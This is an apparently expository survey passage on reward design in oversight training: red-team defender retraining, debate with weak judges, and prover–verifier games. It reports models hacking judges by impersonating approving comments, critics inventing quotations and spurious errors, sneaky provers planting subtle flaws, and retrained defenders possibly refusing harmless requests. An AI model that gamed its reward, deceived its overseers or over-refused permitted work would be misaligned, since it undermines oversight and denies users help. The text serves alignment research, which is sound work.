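An attacker's mistakes can also make a defender too cautious. *DiveR-CT* used successful attacks to retrain the GPT-2 defender. It paired each prompt whose answer scored above 0.5 for toxicity with one of 50 standard refusals, and mixed in twice as many ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. The more diverse attacks made the defender more robust than the other attackers' prompts did, and the defender's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning did not generally fall.

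Those four tests use questions with set answers, so they would not show whether the defender had started to refuse harmless requests, which it might well have done. If the classifier mistakes an odd but harmless exchange for a toxic one, the retraining teaches the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. A novelty reward can increase the number and variety of these mistakes, and the defender may then learn to be cautious on many ordinary topics.

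## Format, length and honesty incentives in debate training

When a novelty or fluency reward draws a red-teaming attacker away from its main objective, fewer of its attacks work, and a second classifier can often confirm the drop. The problem is harder to notice in debate training because the debaters learn from the judge's verdict. If they find a way to mislead the judge, their rewards rise while their answers get worse. Detecting this requires an answer key that is not used in training.

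Kenton and colleagues had such a key for their experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026. It used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, and a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below this and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

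The generator and the critic split the reward according to the judge's eight votes, before any penalties for format or length. The researchers also trained a single-player baseline, in which the judge voted on each solution without seeing a critique, and a model trained on the answer key, as a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Runs |
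|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

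After accuracy peaked in the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

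The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if 73 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 73% of the time without telling good solutions from bad ones. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer in debate.

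Slower training may explain some of that delay. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. These differences could postpone judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, but they would not so easily explain the higher peak.

### Numbered steps

Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without adding a critic. They told the generator to write its visible solution as a series of numbered steps, each under a character limit, and penalized violations. They hoped the judge would find small steps easier to check one at a time.

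Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, and judge hacking ended up more severe, even though the format was intended to make the judge more reliable.

This nearly meets the definition of crowding out, because an answer key confirms the loss and the baseline had no such format. But the researchers do not report how well the generator followed the format, so we can't confirm that the auxiliary score rose. They also changed the prompt and the reward together, so the instruction to write short steps might have caused the loss without any penalty.

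In the main text, the researchers speculate that the format diverted the model's capacity from mathematical reasoning. An appendix states this explanation as fact, but they did not examine the solutions from these runs in detail.

The step format may not have hurt the generator's ability to solve problems, because it applied only to the visible solution. The generator reasons privately before writing that solution, so it could still have worked out the answer in any form. But formatting might have taken up some of its private reasoning, or training might have strengthened habits that suited short steps and hurt longer calculations.

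Lost capacity could account for a lower peak, but it also doesn't explain why the judge became less reliable. Numbered lists may have looked rigorous even when a step was wrong, or the character limit may have removed the justifications in which the judge might have noticed an error. Either would have made the judge easier to fool and given the generator less incentive to improve its mathematics.

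Training on the answer key instead of the judge, with the same format penalties, could separate these explanations because there would be no judge to hack. A fall in accuracy would support the idea that formatting interferes with reasoning, while unchanged accuracy would point to the judge. A second run with the format instruction but no penalty would isolate the effect of the penalty.

The experiment also had no debate version. A critic might have made the steps useful by showing the judge exactly which one was wrong, or might equally have objected to more small omissions. The result is a warning about format penalties in judge-based training, but it doesn't show how they would affect a debate.

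### A penalty that protected the contest

The word limit on critiques had a much better effect. In early runs without it, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long responses. In a later account of the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They describe the runs as preliminary and give no figures.

Accuracy was worse without this auxiliary penalty, so by the test used for crowding out, the penalty helped the main objective. It probably did so by limiting the critic, which restores a difference in score between good and bad solutions. If the critic wins every vote against every solution, a correct solution and a wrong one both score 0. The verdict then provides no signal favoring the correct one, and any format penalties that still vary would determine the generator's update.

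The length penalty has to outweigh the votes a critic can win by padding. If padding a critique wins two more of the eight votes, the critic's reward rises by 0.25, so the penalty at that length must exceed 0.25 for padding to lower the total reward. A judge that favors length more strongly would need a larger penalty.

A word limit also has an advantage over a reward for brevity, which would keep pushing the critic towards saying nothing. The penalty for exceeding the limit is proportional to the excess, so under a limit of 100 words, the critic gains nothing by cutting a critique from 90 words to 60.

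That doesn't explain why the numbered steps did harm, since a generator can fully satisfy that format too. One difference is that the step format constrained the solution, which the designers want to keep, while the word limit constrained the critique, which they discard after training.

The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it had to state its findings briefly. In one example with a 100-word limit, the generator had calculated the minimum of an expression at a value the variables could never reach. The critic explained in a few sentences that an equation would have only one real solution at that value, when the problem required three, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

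Some errors take longer to explain because the critic might need to reconstruct several steps of an argument before a weak judge could see the problem. Kenton and colleagues did not directly observe the word limit suppressing such critiques. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for problems with short solutions, but it is weak evidence about long proofs or large pieces of software.

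A word limit on critiques blocks one way of exploiting the judge but leaves others, including dishonesty. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy stayed stable. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question.

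### An honest instruction without an honest reward

The critic's default prompt instructed it to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and whose second was to help the judge reach the correct conclusion. The critic was supposed to say when the solution was correct, and the prompt described misleading the judge as a failure. A second version instructed the critic to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct.

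The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and Kenton and colleagues found the same behaviour under both prompts. The critic usefully pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but it also complained about harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Training gradually eliminated concessions because the reward made conceding almost always the critic's worst option. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge probably gives all eight votes to the generator, and the critic earns 0. If a petty objection wins even one vote, the critic earns 0.125. Petty objections seldom won a majority, but they didn't need one because the critic was rewarded for each vote.

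This is displacement in the other direction, because the contest reward displaced honesty, which the designers wanted but did not reward. It does not meet the definition of crowding out, since there was no auxiliary reward and the solutions did not become less accurate.

Other runs show that the effect extends beyond honesty. Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Its accuracy started low, but training raised it to nearly the same peak as that of a generator with ordinary instructions. The generator learned to ignore the prompt because giving a correct solution was an easier way to win.

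Training did not correct the critic's dishonesty this time, when the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. Both the instruction and the reward favored misleading the judge, and throughout training the critic kept inventing errors that the judge accepted as real. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

Before these experiments, debate training often required models to argue for falsehoods. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer, so it never has to defend one it judges to be false. But the critic can earn reward only by arguing that the generator is wrong.

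Whether a critic's dishonesty matters depends on which outputs the designers deploy. Kenton and colleagues intend to deploy only the generator's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, so it may lie as long as its pressure produces better solutions. This position is reasonable, but the generator and the critic are the same model with different prompts, so the model retains what it learned from writing the critiques even if they are discarded. In the debates without a rebuttal, the generator's solutions did not develop the impersonation seen in the baseline. When a weak judge allowed the generator a rebuttal, however, the generator also used bold text, capital letters and accusations.

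### Better answers alongside worse critiques

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an openly available model, and a weaker model judged them. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and the judge decided whether to accept it. Training made the proposals more accurate, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, which harshly called solutions inadequate whether or not the solutions contained a mistake.

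Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse because the proposer's update depends on how its solutions compare with one another. The judge can therefore reject most correct solutions and still provide a useful signal. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. In a group with four of each, the average reward is 0.125. Correct solutions score 0.075 above this on average and wrong ones 0.075 below, so training still favours correct solutions. The signal disappears only when the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate, which may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

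The critic learned its harsh language from the votes it won, not from a bonus for emphasis or confidence, so this was judge hacking rather than crowding out. The accuracy of proposals, the main objective, also improved.

The two teams used similar designs, but their results are hard to compare directly. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems in Wells and colleagues' dataset. They think Wells and colleagues limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, to leave some room for improvement. Their own experiments at DeepMind used harder problems, stronger models and a tight limit on critiques. The critic still bluffed in both teams' experiments, and in the DeepMind runs it bluffed most when the judge was weak, so the judge's ability is plausibly part of the explanation.

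### Paying the critic to be honest

If an instruction to be honest is too weak, the obvious next step is to make honesty part of the reward. One proposal is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

It is hard to decide who should determine whether a critique is spurious. The proposer has an incentive to dismiss every objection, so its judgment is not enough. The judge could decide, but the critique has just misled that same judge. A penalty based on the judge's verdict would catch clumsy spurious critiques and miss the convincing ones, which cause most of the damage.

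Even with a perfect judge, the penalty could suppress useful criticism. Suppose the critic suspects an error and thinks there is a probability q that it is real. If it is real, the critic wins and earns 1. If it is not, the critic earns nothing and pays a penalty P. Staying silent earns 0, assuming that the judge accepts unchallenged solutions. The critic does better by speaking only if

q − (1 − q)P > 0, or q > P / (1 + P)

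With a penalty of 0.25, a critic gains on average by raising any suspicion that has more than a 20% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3. Under the largest penalty, a critic would not mention an error it thought 70% likely. Its critiques would look honest, but they would leave out many real errors. Exposing those errors to the judge is the purpose of the debate, so the penalty would clearly be crowding out the main objective.

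A moderate penalty may still be worthwhile. Under these assumptions, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to remove the critic's incentive to raise objections it has identified as false. The right size depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

Kenton and colleagues tested a more direct incentive. They froze the generator and used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so the critic earned reward for defending correct solutions as well as for attacking wrong ones. The critic learned slowly. In a separate run, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well.

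The critic could therefore recognise correct solutions, at least after training, but still had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to give a clear signal or too hard to change. Either would make the honesty reward hard to earn, whereas a petty objection can occasionally win a vote with little effort. If a designer added the two rewards together, the easier one might dominate, as fluency did in red teaming. The experiment used the honesty reward alone, so it doesn't test this. The honesty reward also requires an answer key, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

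A critic seems to need to know more than the judge to be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates without training the debaters and found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This accuracy gives the critic something true to tell the judge, but the reward still determines whether it does so.

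Allowing draws might have been a gentler way to let a critic concede, because a critic that found no error would not have to lose outright. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates with draws did no better than the baseline without a critic. The researchers do not report the reward for a draw, so a different reward might work better.

### Rewards for clarity and emotional appeal

Kenton and colleagues penalised length and format but did not reward style, whereas other systems reward it explicitly. *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used six scores to train models to argue about general topics. Four concern presentation: emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance to the topic. The other two measure the share of factual claims that a web search supports and the share of arguments that follow logically.

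The overall score is the average of all six, so presentation accounts for two-thirds of it. A response that gains 0.3 on each of the four presentation scores and loses 0.5 on each of the other two gains 1.2 points in total and loses 1.0, so its overall score rises. Training used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of responses and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. This training would teach the model to prefer that response even though it is less true and less logical.

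In practice, preference training improved presentation more than facts and logic, but both scores rose. The researchers compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without preference training, keeping supervised training and web search the same. Preference training raised the average presentation score from 0.652 to 0.746 and the average score for facts and logic from 0.643 to 0.704.

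The effect of the style rewards is still unknown, because no version was trained on facts and logic alone. Such a model might have scored well above 0.704. Results from a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, give some reason to suspect that the style rewards held back logic. After the full training, its score from human raters rose from 0.483 to 0.842 for emotional appeal, but only from 0.494 to 0.512 for logical validity. But logic may be harder to teach to a small model. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge trade-offs between the scores and say that their method has no explicit way to handle conflicts.

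The emotional appeal score also correlated more closely with human judgments (0.445) than the factual accuracy score did (0.230). Either the automatic fact checks were noisier or the raters cared less about accuracy. Either way, a designer who tuned the weights to match human opinion would be tempted to give more weight to emotional appeal.

*RebuttalAgent* (2026), a system for answering reviewers' comments on academic papers, also combines several aims in a single reward, with a weight of 0.1 for format and 0.3 each for the model's reasoning, response and diversity. It uses GRPO with groups of five, so these weights would stop controlling the balance whenever only one of the four scores varied within a group. Writing a rebuttal is similar to debate, but no trained opponent replies.

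Rewarding style would matter less if judges could ignore it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by making them wordier, using professional jargon, including logical fallacies, or repeating early information to anchor the reader's opinion. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

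Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. Overall, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change in style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models and had pushed none the other way. The wordier arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so readers may have responded partly to content. But debate training applies a similar selection, since the debater tries many phrasings and each update strengthens those that move the judge. The study therefore suggests that replacing a model judge with a person would not remove the need for limits on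 length and style.

### Whether debaters learn the game

All of these incentives depend on the debaters being able to learn from the contest. Guan and Hou (2026) could not get their debaters to do this in *When Debate Fails*. They tested prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error inside a complicated argument.

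In this game, the prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the smaller claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the process repeats with that claim. When the claims are simple enough, a stronger model labels them true or false. The estimator is trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whichever label is correct. The prover is rewarded for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

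Guan and Hou used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as both prover and estimator, with questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not turn into behaviour that gradient-based training can find, and they call the problem structural. Their evidence is too weak for that, because the prover hardly changed during training, so the results show little about how its incentives would eventually affect its behaviour. Its KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, and it updated only once every five iterations, or 20 times in a run of 100. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, shallow debates and limited computing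 power among the likely causes.

Guan and Hou describe no bonus for style, so their experiment also does not bear directly on crowding out, but it illustrates why debate systems need format rules. In a test without training, some of the estimator's Brier scores appeared to be a perfect zero because it had failed to write a valid probability and the program had nothing to score. If a reward contained the same fault, a model could earn full marks by breaking the format.

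A more general theoretical result suggests that good incentives don't ensure successful learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides. After each debate they learn only the verdict, never the true answer. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the correct answers, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Debaters cooperate by choosing the arguments that reveal the most about the judge's standard, including the relevant counterarguments.

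They also study judges that are sometimes wrong. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem that the best deterministic learner can learn with d mistakes if the judge is reliable. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k, so one wrong verdict in debate can lead to many wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k bad labels eventually add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

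Lechner and colleagues prove this for specially constructed problems, and the learners in those problems lack much of the prior knowledge that language models have. The DeepMind debaters did learn with an imperfect judge. Still, the result gives designers a reason to care about small judge errors even when an added reward seems harmless. If a clarity bonus makes the judge wrong in only a few more debates, the share of correct answers could fall by several times the increase in the judge's error rate.

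## Rewards for checkable reasoning in prover–verifier games

Debate training relies on its judge because it has no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues had a key for their grade-school math problems, but when they rewarded a prover only for correctness, its solutions became hard to follow, partly because it solved each problem in several ways within one answer. When they also rewarded the prover for the verifier's approval, its solutions stayed readable, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

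### A prover with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues aim for completeness, meaning that the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. Neither models nor people can achieve this perfectly, so they look for approximate versions, in which the verifier accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones that an attacker found with limited training.

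One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the prompt sets its role. The sneaky prompt includes an instruction to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid for the user. The verifier comes from the same GPT-4 family, but in the main runs it was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and earlier rounds.
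2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, taking each role half the time. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models then restart from their original weights. Only the collection of solutions carries over, so a solution that fooled one verifier becomes a training example for the next. The two models train on separate halves of the problems.

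In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more steps to fool the verifier, and the flaws in its solutions became subtler. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might go wrong only in turning a sentence into an equation. Learning two opposed roles could have slowed the prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that were always sneaky. Until round 4, these attackers could fool verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the first.

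### Forty-five seconds per solution

The verifier stands in for a human checker, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too. They had 75 contractors judge whether solutions were correct and collected 15,983 judgements. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover.

When the prover was rewarded only for correctness, people became slower and less accurate at checking its work as training progressed. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that human checkers made nearly twice as many errors on the prover's highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was worst on problems the prover could not solve reliably, which is where checking matters most.

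With the verifier in the reward, the trend reversed, and people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they checked them as well as they had checked the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. This happened even though the training used no human judgements of clarity.

The study left out problems for which a prover produced only correct or only incorrect solutions in 128 attempts. These made up about a third of the problems in each round, so the results provide little evidence about the easiest and hardest ones. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

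### What the tax measures

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee later put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. OpenAI describes the same result as half the improvement from correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

Which objective was displaced depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is right answers, accuracy is the main objective, and the reward for the verifier's approval displaced some of it. A designer who wants oversight might gladly accept a loss of 20 points in accuracy, because the main objective is then checkability, which training on correctness alone displaced.

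But people don't necessarily accept fewer wrong solutions when the solutions are clearer. Suppose that people misjudge 25% of the accurate prover's solutions and 12.5% of the legible prover's, with the same error rate for right and wrong solutions. The accurate prover is wrong 20% of the time, so 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of its solutions are wrong but accepted. The legible prover is wrong 40% of the time, so its share is also 0.40 × 0.125 = 5%. People would also accept more correct solutions from the accurate prover, 60% of its total compared with 52.5% for the legible prover.

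The error rates in this example are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reports. With these numbers, the benefits of legibility do not outweigh its drawbacks when the prover is trying to answer correctly. The case for legibility is stronger when the prover might be trying to mislead, because its usual accuracy is then no reason to trust its answer.

The 20-point gap may also overstate how much rewarding approval reduces accuracy, because the two provers did not have equal training. The correctness-only prover trained for up to 8,000 steps. The helpful prover restarted each round, spent half its training in the sneaky role, and stopped when the sneaky role caught up.

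The sneaky role may also have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy more directly. Within each round, that accuracy rose for most of the training but fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it fell because the two roles share weights, so the same network is learning to give right answers under one prompt and wrong answers under another. The solutions in the main human study came from the end of each round, after this drop. If shared weights are the cause, they account for some of the legibility tax, and a helpful prover with its own weights would avoid that part.

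Another possible cause is that the prover could not reason privately. It had to work through the problem in its visible solution, so a reward for writing clearly also restricted how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their estimate of the tax too pessimistic. However, private reasoning might not remove the whole tax. The generator in Kenton and colleagues' experiments reasoned privately, and its accuracy still fell when they required numbered steps in the visible solution.

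### Three ways to pay the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. In the formulas below, V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is that score minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. An answer fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky.

The signed reward (Signed Relative Convincingness in the paper) puts convincing the verifier first:

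R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the answer fits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the answer does not fit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

The gated reward (Correctness-Gated Convincingness) pays for convincingness only when the answer fits the role:

R = V if the answer fits the role

R = −2 otherwise

The value −2 is lower than practically any score the verifier gives. The score-only reward has no roles and pays for convincingness alone:

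R = V

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of 0, so that V and V′ are the same:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

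Only the gated reward ranks both correct solutions above both wrong ones. The signed reward is higher for a fairly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one, and it is the same for all unconvincing solutions.

The difference is clearest when the helpful prover gets every answer wrong. If four wrong solutions have scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, the signed reward gives them −0.3, −0.1, −1 and −1, so training favours the two with higher scores. The gated reward gives all four −2, so training favours none of them. Judging by the formulas, the signed reward should be more likely to displace accuracy.

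The gated reward also matches the theory better. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to the strategy that does best when the prover plays its own best response. The proof requires that any answer that fits the prover's role earns more than any answer that doesn't, and that more convincing answers earn more among those that fit. The signed reward breaks this rule whenever a solution scores below average.

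Yet training went worse with the gated reward. The verifier should become harder to fool with each round, as it did with the signed reward. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to learn to make them convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that the helpful and sneaky provers came to write in distinct styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that recognises the style can predict correctness without checking the mathematics. Training on such examples teaches the verifier little about errors, and a sneaky prover could later fool it by changing style.

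To look for this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the signed reward, the model scored close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

The reward formulas may explain this. Under the gated reward, a sneaky prover gains by giving any wrong answer, even a clumsy one, because its reward then rises above −2. Under the signed reward, a clumsy wrong answer earns −1, the same as an unconvincing correct one, so the sneaky prover gains nothing from a wrong answer unless it is also convincing. The pressure to be convincing could keep its style close to the helpful prover's.

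This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment does not establish whether distinct styles produced a poor verifier or a poor verifier gave the sneaky prover no incentive to imitate the helpful one. Tuning may also have put the gated reward at a disadvantage, because Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of old and new solutions to suit the signed reward at one verifier size, then used the same mixture for the gated reward. They say that better settings or more rounds might have helped. They also did not test the gated reward's solutions on people.

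The result is therefore a reason for caution about one gated reward in a game with a sneaky role, but only weak evidence against gates in general. It concerns the verifier's robustness and doesn't show whether the gate preserved the helpful prover's accuracy.

The score-only reward is designed to produce judge hacking. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on the verifier's score alone until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but they did not always resist attackers trained with the other rewards. People's accuracy did not clearly improve over the rounds, although this finding comes from the flawed pilot.

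### The size of the verifier

Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, it went wrong in two different ways.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable, and the prover was both inaccurate and hard to follow. In one sample, the prover is asked a man's age, repeatedly promises to introduce "useful concepts", and then gives a total in dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions, so its approval ends up rewarding the prover for empty phrases.

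When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but poorly legible, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They cannot rule out that poor settings caused the failures at both extremes of verifier size.

A designer can shift the balance between accuracy and checkability by changing the verifier's size, without changing the reward formula. This works somewhat like adjusting a weight in the formula, but less predictably, since making the verifier too small damages both objectives. The size that works best for training may also not be the best match for a human checker.

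### Later evidence on the tax

The closest thing to a replication comes from Kim and Lee, who ran the ordinary game with much smaller models. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, and their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained on correctness only | 57.0% |
| Trained in the prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

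The game kept about 27% of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in the original experiment. Kim and Lee also saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall after some training, as Kirchner and colleagues had.

This confirms that the tax is not limited to OpenAI's models, but its size is hard to interpret. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and divided the verifier's scores by their spread, because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. No people judged the solutions, so we don't know how much legibility improved as accuracy fell. Kim and Lee attribute the tax to the combined objective, which they avoid by using a separate translator model, but they note that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be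 another main cause.

Other experiments have found that models can be rewarded for readable reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on puzzles and other tasks that a program can mark. They call a model's reasoning sufficient if a stronger model reaches the same answer whether it sees the reasoning alone or the question as well. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that influences the answer improved both properties and matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone.

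This may be partly because the reasoning contributed little on many of these tasks. Where it ended up insufficient and didn't influence the answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Changing reasoning that the model doesn't need shouldn't reduce performance much. In grade-school mathematics, a prover with no private reasoning has to work out the answer in the text that the verifier reads, so restrictions on that text are more likely to reduce performance.

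Yu and colleagues also use a standard that is easier to meet than soundness. Their checker never faces a prover that is trying to deceive it, and reasoning can be sufficient even if it leaves out steps or leads to a wrong answer. Their results are good evidence that clarity can be achieved with little loss on the main objective, but they do not show the same for resistance to deception.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similarly small drop in performance from rewarding a simpler kind of readability. Without a reward for keeping to one language, a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward prevented this but slightly reduced performance in coding, while performance in mathematics stayed about the same.

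A comparison of finished models gives weak evidence that making reasoning easier to check reduces accuracy. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, and reasoning length explained little of this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness.

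There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first for usefulness and was among the three most accurate models. The 12 models differ in size, data and training, so we cannot conclude from the correlation that making any one of them more legible would make it less accurate. At most, the correlation suggests that current training does not produce both legibility and accuracy by default.

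The conflict largely disappears when the task is to write a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a trained verifier's score as the reward for a proof generator. A proof that fails a competent check has failed at the task, even if its final line is correct. The verifier's approval is therefore a proxy for the main objective, and the chief danger is judge hacking. The generator also tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the external verifier disagreed, so training rewarded accurate self-assessment too.

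In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows a theoretical limit of this format by constructing a problem that has a valid proof protocol, but where reaching the game's equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a valid protocol. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem avoids this partly by assuming that the prover can be any deterministic function, an assumption that doesn't hold for language models.

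In Hammond and Adam-Day's alternative, the verifier can question the prover over several messages. They tested it with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program contained a planted bug. Questioning improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The prover only discussed existing code, so the experiment measures how much the exchange helps the verifier, but not any loss in the prover's ability to solve problems.

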